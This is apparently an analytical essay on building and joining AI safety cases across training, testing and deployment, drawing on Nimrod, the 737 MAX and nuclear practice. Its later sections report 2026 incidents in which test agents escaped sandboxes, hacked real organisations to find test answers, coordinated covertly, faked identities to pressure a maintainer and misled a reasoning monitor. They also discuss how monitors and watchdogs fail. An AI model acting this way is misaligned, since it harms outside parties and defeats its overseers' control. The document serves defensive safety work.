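ONR's guide also reprints a list of traps that Kelly published in 2008, before the inquiry reported. One is the "apologetic safety case", which explains away a flaw so that nobody has to redesign the system. Another is the "illusion of pictures", where a large coloured diagram makes readers more confident than the argument justifies. Kelly thought the worst trap was treating the document as the goal. He had already written in 2003 that a project can have a document called the Safety Case but no safety case, because the document contains no convincing argument.

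Reform has been slow. In his December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Military aviation now uses one Air System Safety Case, supported by separate safety assessments, and the regulator's manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. Yet ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (June 2026) announced shorter guidance after a government taskforce had called for a fundamental reset. ONR wants safety cases to become practical documents again, which operators use to run their plants rather than write mainly to satisfy the regulator. The nuclear industry has used safety cases for about 60 years under a regulator with legal powers. AI companies have neither that experience nor such a regulator, so they should expect the paperwork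 problem to be at least as bad.

### The 737 MAX: a change after the assessment

American regulators certify airliners against detailed rules, and manufacturers submit separate safety assessments for different systems, with no overall safety case. One of the functions to be assessed on the Boeing 737 MAX was MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. That version could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when triggered by two different kinds of measurement together.

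In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. At those speeds, it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and a reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The US National Transportation Safety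 Board found in 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, but had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause.

Splitting contributed more directly here than with Nimrod, because the knowledge needed to see the danger was spread across documents and teams. But a single safety case would have helped only if someone had reopened it when the limit changed. Replacing 0.6 with 2.5 degrees in the context of its top-level claim would have put every claim beneath it in doubt. If the old figure had stayed in the diagram, the whole argument would have been about the earlier design.

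### What carries over to AI models

AI developers could copy the timing of the reports fairly easily. A report would be due before each step that raises the risk or is hard to undo, such as starting a large training run, giving the model to staff or publishing its parameters. Each report would also list what later stages depend on. A pretraining report could record, for example, that the release argument will need a readable chain of thought, and anyone who wanted to change the architecture would then have to address that entry. Formal handovers and lists of open issues don't depend on a mature technology either, and Nimrod and the 737 MAX suggest that they matter more than the number of documents.

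The contents of the early reports are harder for AI developers to copy. Engineers could assign an engine controller a failure rate in advance because they had millions of hours of experience with similar engines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* says that classical safety cases also assume engineers can find the hazards by systematic analysis. Before a training run, AI developers can commit to stopping if they see certain results, but they can't yet assign the model a credible failure rate.

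The older industries also assume that systems change slowly, which isn't true of AI models. Their safety arguments change little between design changes or certifications, yet Kelly and McDermid report in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that many safety engineers have difficulty keeping their cases up to date. A review every ten years would be useless for a model that its developer alters several times a year. Companies that build products on someone else's model may not even know when it changes. Some researchers therefore propose dynamic safety cases, which take in new data while the system is running.

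Unknown hazards make review after release more important for AI than for a reactor or an engine. ASEMS requires people to keep trying to refute a safety case for as long as the system is in use, and to reassess the system if they find evidence against the case. If the evidence is serious enough, the ministry can withdraw the system from service. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, so its last safety argument before release has to allow for hazards discovered later.

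## How to write separate arguments that can be joined

A company that writes separate arguments for training, testing, internal use and public use has to write each one so that the next author can build on it. Each author therefore lists the argument's assumptions, which are everything it relies on from outside its own phase, and its guarantees, which are what later phases may rely on if the assumptions hold. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, borrowed this method from software engineering, where the computer scientist Cliff Jones had used it to reason about operations that can interfere with one another.

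A phase argument supports the statement "if A, then G", which is weaker than G. For the whole chain to hold, something outside it, such as a security audit, has to support the first phase's assumptions. Each later phase's assumptions have to follow from guarantees already given, and all the guarantees together have to imply the top-level claim. The lists for an invented model M might begin like this:

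| Phase argument | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company's servers are secure; the training logs are complete | Checkpoint 7 came from the logged run; no reward in that run depended on what M wrote in its chain of thought |
| Testing | Testers have checkpoint 7; nothing in training taught M to write harmless-looking reasoning | M fails every task on a list of cyberattacks, even without its refusals; a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts |
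| Internal use | Staff run checkpoint 7 with that monitor switched on | No copy of M has altered its own weights, its safeguards or the test records |
| Public use | The service runs checkpoint 7 with the tools and limits used in testing | In its first year, the service has at most a 0.4% chance of contributing to a catastrophe |

### Checking the joins

Two entries can seem to match when they don't. In the table, the training team guarantees that no reward depended on the chain of thought, while the testers assume that nothing in training taught M to write harmless-looking reasoning. If the team had also fine-tuned M on transcripts that people had tidied up, the guarantee would still be true, but the assumption might not be. The testers need a stronger guarantee or evidence of their own. The meaning of a word can also shift between authors. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*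 (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "uplift", the extra help an attacker gets from a model, which may have a stricter meaning near the top of an argument than in the claims below.

Guarantees also apply only under certain conditions. In one of Kelly's examples, one module of a safety case holds for temperatures of 10–20°C and another for 20–30°C, so an engineer can't combine them to cover either range. An AI developer would have the same problem if testers ran M on tasks of up to 50 steps and customers then let it work for 500. Kelly advises authors not to narrow the context more than their argument requires. He also advises them to require no more from other modules than they need, and to specify a result instead of a method. If the public-use argument works with a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage attempts, its author should require 90% and leave the choice of monitor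 open. The company can then replace the monitor without rewriting the argument.

The chain also breaks if the model changes between phases. Fine-tuning, for example, produces a different model even if the name stays the same. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that testers and customers have the same file, but a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards, so the authors have to record those too. If anything differs, someone has to argue that the difference doesn't matter for the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes updates to a supplier's model as outside the control of companies that build on it. Those companies can't check that the model hasn't changed unless the supplier fixes the version or reports every update.

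Every hazard needs an owner, a named person who must show that the risk is acceptable across all phases. The lists of assumptions and guarantees don't ensure this, because a hazard that nobody thought about appears on neither. For example, an outside testing firm might keep a copy of M's weights after its contract ends. If the training team secured only its own servers and the release team secured only the public service, neither has made a claim about that copy. A separate list of hazards, with the owner and relevant phases beside each, would reveal the gap. Some hazards arise only from combinations, such as a model and its monitor failing on the same input. Kelly says modular safety cases can deal with the behaviour of a whole system, but he requires separate modules for interactions.

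Finally, GSN's rule against claims that support themselves also applies across modules. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) lets two modules support each other as long as the claims inside them don't form a circle, so a reviewer has to trace individual claims. For instance, the training module can rely on the testers' measurements of an earlier model while the testers' module relies on the new model's training logs. Evidence can also be circular. The checklist by Barrett and colleagues includes the case of an evaluation that is cited to show that a model lacks some ability, but whose designers had assumed that AI systems lack it.

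### References and contracts

In the modular version of GSN, each phase argument can be a module. Its author marks some claims as public, and other authors can cite those claims with an "away goal", a box that repeats the claim and names the module supporting it. Under the standard, anyone who cites a claim this way asserts that its context is consistent with that of their own argument. A release author who cites a test result therefore asserts that the test conditions are consistent with those of the public service.

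Each module also has an interface, which summarizes the claims it supports, the claims it needs other modules to support, and its evidence and context. Kelly wants the interface to include context from deep inside the argument as well as from the top. He mentions the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the danger of reusing a component without knowing its hidden assumptions. The rocket's first flight failed in 1996, after engineers reused software from Ariane 4.

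To join two modules, Kelly first matches the claims that need support in each with the claims on offer in the other. He then checks that their evidence and context are consistent, and that every reference points to something that exists. The authors record the result in a contract. If someone later rewrites one module, the other authors need only check that it still meets the contract. A contract between the testing and public-use arguments for model M might contain these entries:

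| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim that needs support | Public use: no user can get M to carry out an attack on the list |
| Claim that supports it | Testing: M fails every task on the list, even without its refusals |
| Reason to accept the match | The tasks are easier than the attacks, and the testers had more time and expertise than likely attackers |
| Shared context | Checkpoint 7, with the same tools |
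| Mismatch and remedy | Testers stopped at 50 steps; the service will also stop at 50 until they have tested longer tasks |

Kelly's original contract was a table with no place to record why a match should be accepted. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that when a group of aerospace companies tried his method on an aircraft system in 2006, the engineers had trouble fitting the necessary information into the tables. The tables were also separate from the diagrams, and nothing in the diagrams showed that they existed. The paper proposes writing each contract as a small GSN argument, with its own strategy and justification. The current standard allows either form.

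The companies also found it very hard to show that two modules had consistent context, because teams working on different parts of a system describe different things. Fenn and colleagues therefore require only that the supporting claim holds wherever the other module needs it and that both sets of assumptions can be true at once. Checking even this takes careful reading. In one of their examples, a claim about all the partitions of an aircraft computer rests on evidence that covers only two of them, a limit stated in a note further down. Similarly, a claim that M refuses dangerous requests could rest on tests in English alone.

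Modular arguments work best when the system has parts that engineers can keep apart. Bate and Kelly (2003) say designers have to plan for properties such as independence. In an aircraft computer, for instance, the operating system can stop one program from overwriting another's memory, and every module can rely on that. The phases of an AI model's life have no similar separation, because whatever the model learned in training stays in the weights that the public uses. A contract can record that dependence but can't remove it. Developers can create some separation, for example by keeping test questions out of the training data and by building the monitor from a different model.

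### Adding up the risk

The authors also have to combine their estimates of risk. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1.0% chance that M causes a catastrophe, and allows 0.2% for training, 0.1% for testing, 0.3% for internal use and 0.4% for public use (these numbers are invented). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the total is at most 1.0% however the events are related. Proving that the four are independent would only lower that limit from 1.0% to 0.997%.

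The sum can still mislead if each figure is true only under some assumption. Say that all four authors assume M isn't hiding dangerous abilities. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and a catastrophe then has a 20% chance, the total becomes:

0.95 × 1.0% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The rule about sums still holds. The four figures were the chances of a catastrophe if the assumption is true, but the company added them as though they were the full chances. Just over half of the risk now comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, which isn't in anyone's budget. A shared assumption therefore needs its own line in the budget and someone responsible for it. To get back to 1.0%, the company could gather enough evidence to reduce the chance that the assumption is false to 1%, and cut the four phase budgets to a total of 0.8%.

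Shared causes of failure matter more when an argument relies on several checks. Suppose a review of the training data, a set of tests and a monitor would each miss a bad model 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that 5% of the time all three fail for the same reason, such as the model's ability to tell when people are checking it. The chance that a bad model gets through is then 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%, around 50 times higher. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would only lower it to 5.0%, whereas halving how often the shared failure occurs would lower it to 2.6%.

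Clymer and colleagues discuss this problem for an AI agent whose actions pass through several "watchdog" models. The watchdogs could make the same mistakes because developers trained them on similar data. One jailbreak could work on all of them, or someone could have planted a trigger phrase in the training data that makes every model misbehave. The models might also be waiting for a chance to misbehave together. Developers who release a system in stages have a good chance of noticing unrelated failures, because these should become more frequent before they start to coincide. Failures with a common cause may come without warning. The watchdogs work during deployment, but several of these causes originate in training, so an owner who sees only the deployment argument could easily miss them.

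Clymer and colleagues combine the probabilities for two checks without assuming independence, using the rule P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). To apply it, a developer can collect the bad cases that one check missed and run the other check on those. If the first check misses 100 of 1,000 bad cases and the second misses 60 of those 100, together they miss 6%. Multiplying two separate miss rates of 10% would have given 1%. This method finds shared weaknesses only among the cases the testers thought to include, so the checks could still share a weakness that nobody has tested for.

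### Stating confidence

The budget gives the risk if the arguments are right, but the people who approve a release also need to know how likely the arguments are to be right. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose predictions of sun come true 19 times out of 20, which justifies 95% confidence in the forecast. The formula above combines the risk estimate with the confidence in it. A reviewer who is 95% confident in an argument for a 1.0% risk, and who thinks the risk would be 20% if the argument were wrong, should put the overall risk at 1.95%.

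Barrett and colleagues tried out a method called Assurance 2.0 on part of a published template for a cybersecurity case. That part claims that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. A reviewer gives seven probabilities, one for the evidence behind each of the three supporting claims and one for each linking step in the reasoning. The "product" method multiplies them, which assumes that they are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues say this method also assumes independence, but its result is a lower limit on the overall probability even without that assumption, for the same reason that the risk budget doesn't need it.

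With sample values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, along with values for the linking steps, the product method gave a confidence of about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. For 95% confidence in this small part of the case, each of the seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%. Joining phases lowers confidence in a similar way. If a company has 95% confidence in each of four phase arguments, and the top-level claim needs all four, the sum of doubts guarantees only 80% confidence in that claim.

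These methods make a thorough case look worse than a careless one, because every extra claim adds some doubt. They also can't represent claims that depend on each other. For example, the claims that staff will detect the attack and that they will shut down the model might be linked if the same few employees had to do both. More complex methods, such as Bayesian networks, can represent this but need more numbers, which are often guesses. Barrett and colleagues conclude that trustworthy figures are hard to get but that trying to produce them improves the case. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they also tested having language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities.

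A rule without numbers may be more useful for joined arguments. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt about one claim leaves every claim above it unsupported until someone refutes the doubt, changes the case or the system, or accepts what remains as a residual risk. The claim that the model is safe to release would therefore be unsupported while a question about the training logs remained open, even if a different team had written the release argument. GSN can help the reader find such doubts because an author can attach a separate argument about confidence to a single link in the diagram, including a link between modules.

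### Which arguments can stand alone

How well a phase argument can stand alone depends on the reason for safety it rests on. Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model cannot cause harm, that safeguards would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to. They compare these to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is a baby, is in jail, or doesn't steal.

| Argument | Main evidence | What it needs from other phases |
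|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards | Tests of the model after fine-tuning it to do its best on dangerous tasks | Training hasn't taught it to resist the fine-tuning; it gains no dangerous ability after the tests |
| Control: the model couldn't cause the harm given the safeguards | Attacks by testers on the system as the company will deploy it | Nobody can steal the weights; any AI model used as a monitor is reliable |
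| Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but won't | Records of training and study of the model's inner workings, as well as its behaviour in tests | Training produced the intended tendencies, and they last in new situations |

Inability arguments are the easiest to write separately, because most of the evidence comes from one set of tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing a model on easier versions of a dangerous task. If it fails those too, there is a margin of safety, and the testing team can give a guarantee that still holds if people get slightly better at using the model. The team still needs to know that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues name several ways fine-tuning could fail to do this, including too little data and, in a sufficiently advanced model, deliberate resistance.

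A control argument needs little evidence from training, because the company assumes the worst about the model and so doesn't have to show what training did to the model's aims. The company does have to test the exact combination of model, monitor and permissions it will deploy, and repeat the tests if an important part changes. If the company relies on an AI monitor that it assumes to be reliable, it also needs a trustworthiness argument for the monitor, which raises questions about training again.

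Trustworthiness arguments are the hardest to separate from training, because good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out hidden aims. Even a very large number of tests may miss a rare input that makes the model misbehave.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control and then on trustworthiness as models become more powerful. A very capable model will have some dangerous abilities, and it may find ways round the safeguards that no tester considered. If Clymer and colleagues are right, separate phase arguments will become harder to write as models improve. For still more powerful systems, they describe a fourth kind of argument, in which people defer to an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. A company making that argument would also have to show that the adviser is trustworthy, so the case for one model would depend on the training of another.

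### A case that continues training during use

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out a trustworthiness argument in some detail. In its scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research in an isolated datacentre. Developers send in a question, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main fear is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by inventing results that people can't easily check.

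To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who is right, and the training process rewards them accordingly. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement. If the rules are good, neither side can do better than by being honest, which here means giving correct answers. The safety case has four main claims:

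1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, and it isn't holding back good moves.
2. An agent that plays well makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The agent won't become significantly less honest during deployment, so its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit.
4. The company can tolerate errors at that rate, because serious sabotage would take many bad actions.

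These claims can be read as a chain of assumptions and guarantees, but claims 2 and 3 depend on the same judges. Claims 1 and 2 belong to training and guarantee a low error rate. Claim 3 starts from that rate and guarantees a limit during use, which claim 4 assumes. The evidence for claim 3 is more training. While the agent works, the company continues to hold debates about its answers and actions, and regularly retrains it with the same reward as before. If the judges have a systematic blind spot, the agent can learn to exploit it in the original training, and the later training won't correct it. Claims 2 and 3 would then fail together. A reviewer of the deployment argument would have to examine the same judges, the same rules and the same evidence that the agent isn't holding back, which is most of the training reviewer's work.

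The continued training could also weaken claim 4. Buhl and colleagues note that the training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do serious damage. The same training that supports one claim's guarantee would then undermine the next claim's assumption. Someone needs to be responsible for this kind of hazard across both arguments.

An average error rate also doesn't limit the number of errors in any one run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and makes errors in 0.1% of them, an average of 10 per run, and that sabotage would take 50. The average is well below 50, but over 100 runs it is compatible with 1,000 errors in one run and none in the others. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. Buhl and colleagues add that the runs must be unable to coordinate, since otherwise errors could accumulate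 from one to the next. That is their reason for resetting the datacentre.

Buhl and colleagues do separate one part of the system more cleanly. A second copy of the model, the "oracle", advises the company's staff but can't run code. It needs its own argument about risks such as manipulation and blackmail. The sketch also includes the claim that using the agent and the oracle together doesn't increase the risk, for instance through secret coordination. This claim serves the same purpose as Kelly's separate module for interactions, although the notation is different.

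In May 2025 they wrote that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. They didn't know how to show reliably that an agent wasn't holding back in training, and they expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. The sketch also covers only settings where a few errors can't do great harm. Where one error could be catastrophic, retraining after a mistake would be too late, so the company would need evidence, before the model's first use, that the model isn't merely pretending to share its developers' aims.

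## Arguing that training and testing are themselves safe

A model can do damage before its developer decides whether to deploy it. During reinforcement learning, it may write and run code, use tools and sometimes reach the internet. During tests for dangerous abilities, it may have the same tools and be told to attack something, without the filters that would normally stop it. A safety case that covers only deployment uses training and testing as sources of evidence but leaves out the harm the model can do during them.

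Testers have a good reason to turn the filters off, since an inability argument needs tests without safeguards. The evidence for a release therefore often comes from conditions more dangerous than the release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in that kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). A safety case for ChatGPT could therefore have been correct without covering the test.

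According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so it would never have had a release case. Testing also continues after release. Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners when AISI's test of it went wrong in late July. An argument that testing is safe should therefore cover every test of the model, before or after its release.

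### Harmful code during training

Most research on dangerous behaviour looks at finished models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, tested whether models would add harmful code to their answers during reinforcement learning. They gave small language models ordinary programming problems, ran the code that the models wrote, and rewarded solutions that worked. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In one prompt, they told the model that a file recorded its training performance and that its developers might abandon it if it did badly. The reward didn't depend on that file, so tampering with it wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense.

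They wrote 108 prompts, 36 at each of three levels. At level 1 the prompt told the model to do something harmful, at level 2 it only hinted, and at level 3 it gave background information and no suggestion. The harmful acts included altering recorded scores, deleting another model's files, exhausting the computer's memory and sending private data to an outside server. A training run scored 1 if the model produced harmful code at least once and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

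| Model | Level 1: told to | Level 2: hint | Level 3: background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 72.2 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking on (reasoning) | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
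| Qwen3-8B with thinking on (reasoning) | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A run with one harmful attempt counts the same as a run with many, so a score of 74.4% doesn't mean three quarters of Llama's answers were harmful. This is still a sensible measure for an argument about containment, because one deleted file or one leak may be enough to undermine the argument.

The models that reason before answering mostly scored lower. Zhang and colleagues think these models concentrated on the programming problem and ignored the system prompt. Two of them lost this advantage when they worked as simple agents that had to search a folder for the problem and found the background information in a file next to it. With the level 3 background, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 3.3% to 84.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.8% to 69.2%. The file's name marked it as an important message, which may have increased the effect.

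In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the background information in documents for a simulated pre-training phase and left it out of the later reinforcement learning. When these documents made up 10% of a set of 100, the model did nothing harmful. When they made up 30% and read like ordinary company news, the model sometimes acted harmfully, and scores reached 100% in three of the four scenarios tested. No real pre-training set would contain nearly as high a proportion of text about one company's training files, but the experiment shows that a reviewer who looked only at the reinforcement learning could miss a cause in the earlier data.

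The reward also affected how often models wrote harmful code. When Llama was rewarded only for working code, it wrote harmful code less often over 60 steps of training, because it tended to write harmful code instead of a solution and so failed the task. When it was also rewarded for following instructions, it wrote harmful code more often, at least in a scenario where the system prompt told it to leak data. Teaching models beforehand to refuse harmful requests helped with two Qwen models but hardly at all with Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that refuses dangerous questions from users will also behave well in training.

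None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the prompts to encourage the behaviour. They say it needs particular conditions and probably occurs only occasionally in current practice. The study is better evidence about defences than about how often the behaviour occurs. Several open-source projects for this kind of training run the model's code without a sandbox (an isolated environment), and some sandboxes allow network access by default. Even a strict sandbox may not stop code from using up memory or disk space and crashing the training run.

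### The incidents of summer 2026

The incidents that summer involved much more capable models. OpenAI was testing several of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents used previously unknown flaws in a service inside it to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission.

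According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, because it depended on files on the internet that the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get round the block and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for each other, and by 26 May some had got online without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

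On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to the ExploitGym tests, and on-call staff decided that the run didn't have to stop. The agents overloaded the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Another alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July.

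This disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved four different models, and all happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside partner.

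In each test, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic contacted two of the first three organisations, neither had noticed anything. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but revised this in September, having concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

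AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

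AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and says it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while 10 in 122 is about 1 in 12. The tasks, models and connections differed too much to compare the rates directly, but either is worrying when companies do many thousands of runs. But such incidents aren't inevitable. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

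### What each argument has to claim

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to meet the conditions described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These conditions and the changes at OpenAI and AISI suggest five claims that a phase argument for training or testing should include.

| Claim | Training | Testing |
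|---|---|---|
| Containment | The model's code can't affect outside systems, even if the run produces a much more capable checkpoint than expected | The model can't reach anything outside the exercise, and someone has checked this before the evaluation starts |
| Live monitoring | A monitor can stop harmful actions as they happen, and training doesn't teach the model to evade it | A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise can stop the run |
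| Solvable tasks | The model can complete each task by the intended route, or earn reward by reporting that the task is broken | The intended route works, or the model can safely give up |
| Stated scope | Each task makes clear which tools and systems the model may use | Each prompt lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits |
| Weight security | Neither a thief nor the model itself can copy a checkpoint out of the company | Testers protect any weights they hold and the credentials that give access to the model |

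Containment is hard to argue for because a developer has to build the sandbox before testing shows what the model can do. If the argument for the sandbox relies on the model being too weak to escape, and the evidence of weakness comes from tests inside that sandbox, the argument is circular. Anthropic's conditions partly address this. Before an evaluation, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. By default, the real evaluation then runs with no outside connection except to the model itself. OpenAI's sandbox had also passed tests before July, so the argument shouldn't depend on a single barrier. OpenAI is now adding controls so that one compromised service doesn't give agents internet access.

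All three organisations had monitoring, but it covered the wrong activities or worked too late. OpenAI used models to read the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic mostly checked a sample of test transcripts afterwards, and it didn't find the January incident until August. Anthropic now has a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to modify the classifier for training, because a model that loses reward whenever it is caught may learn to evade the monitor. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

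A safety case that relies on monitoring needs evidence that the monitoring works. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed Mythos 5's attack because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this too. Anthropic therefore asks testers to monitor actions and network traffic as well as reasoning. The people who receive an alert also need to know when they must act on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

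Tasks that were broken, or seemed impossible, played a part at all three organisations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding similar checks. But the hardest tests may have no known solution, which is partly why testers use them. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, and a testing argument might be able to rely on that behaviour when nobody can show that a task is solvable. Neither remedy is enough by itself, because some agents at AISI misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

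A statement of scope takes almost no effort to write, but none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents had one. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment. A statement of fact may be false, and a model that finds an internet connection after being told there is none may decide that whatever it reaches is simulated. Stating the scope isn't enough on its own, though, because some models disobeyed it in later replays of the incidents.

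Weight security used to be mainly about thieves, but Anthropic now also plans for its own models hacking their way out of its systems. The training argument has to cover every checkpoint, including those the company doesn't expect to use. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype and restricted access to it. Outside testers often have only a key that lets them run the model, not the weights. METR reported that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for public models and used up a large amount of credit. Someone who stole a key to an unreleased model with its filters off could do far more damage. Anthropic wants testers to keep such keys outside the test environment.

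Both companies stopped some work while they made these changes. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and later resumed them under the new conditions. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted most reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. In a phase argument for training, a company could state in advance which findings would make it pause and what it would have to show before restarting.

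Some of these conditions make a test less realistic. A human attacker has the internet and no list of forbidden targets, so a model that fails a challenge under the new conditions might succeed when a real attacker uses it. That would weaken the release argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities. AISI wants to keep some realism and will require staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic may allow internet access in tests of unreleased models if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. The contract between the testing argument and the release argument should record these restrictions. Otherwise, the release team may assume that a model that failed in a sealed sandbox would fail under any conditions.

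### Would a whole-life case have caught the gap?

Anthropic was already strengthening its security before the incidents. From early April, it had reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also expanded its monitoring of the agents its staff used. But it wrote on 31 August that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

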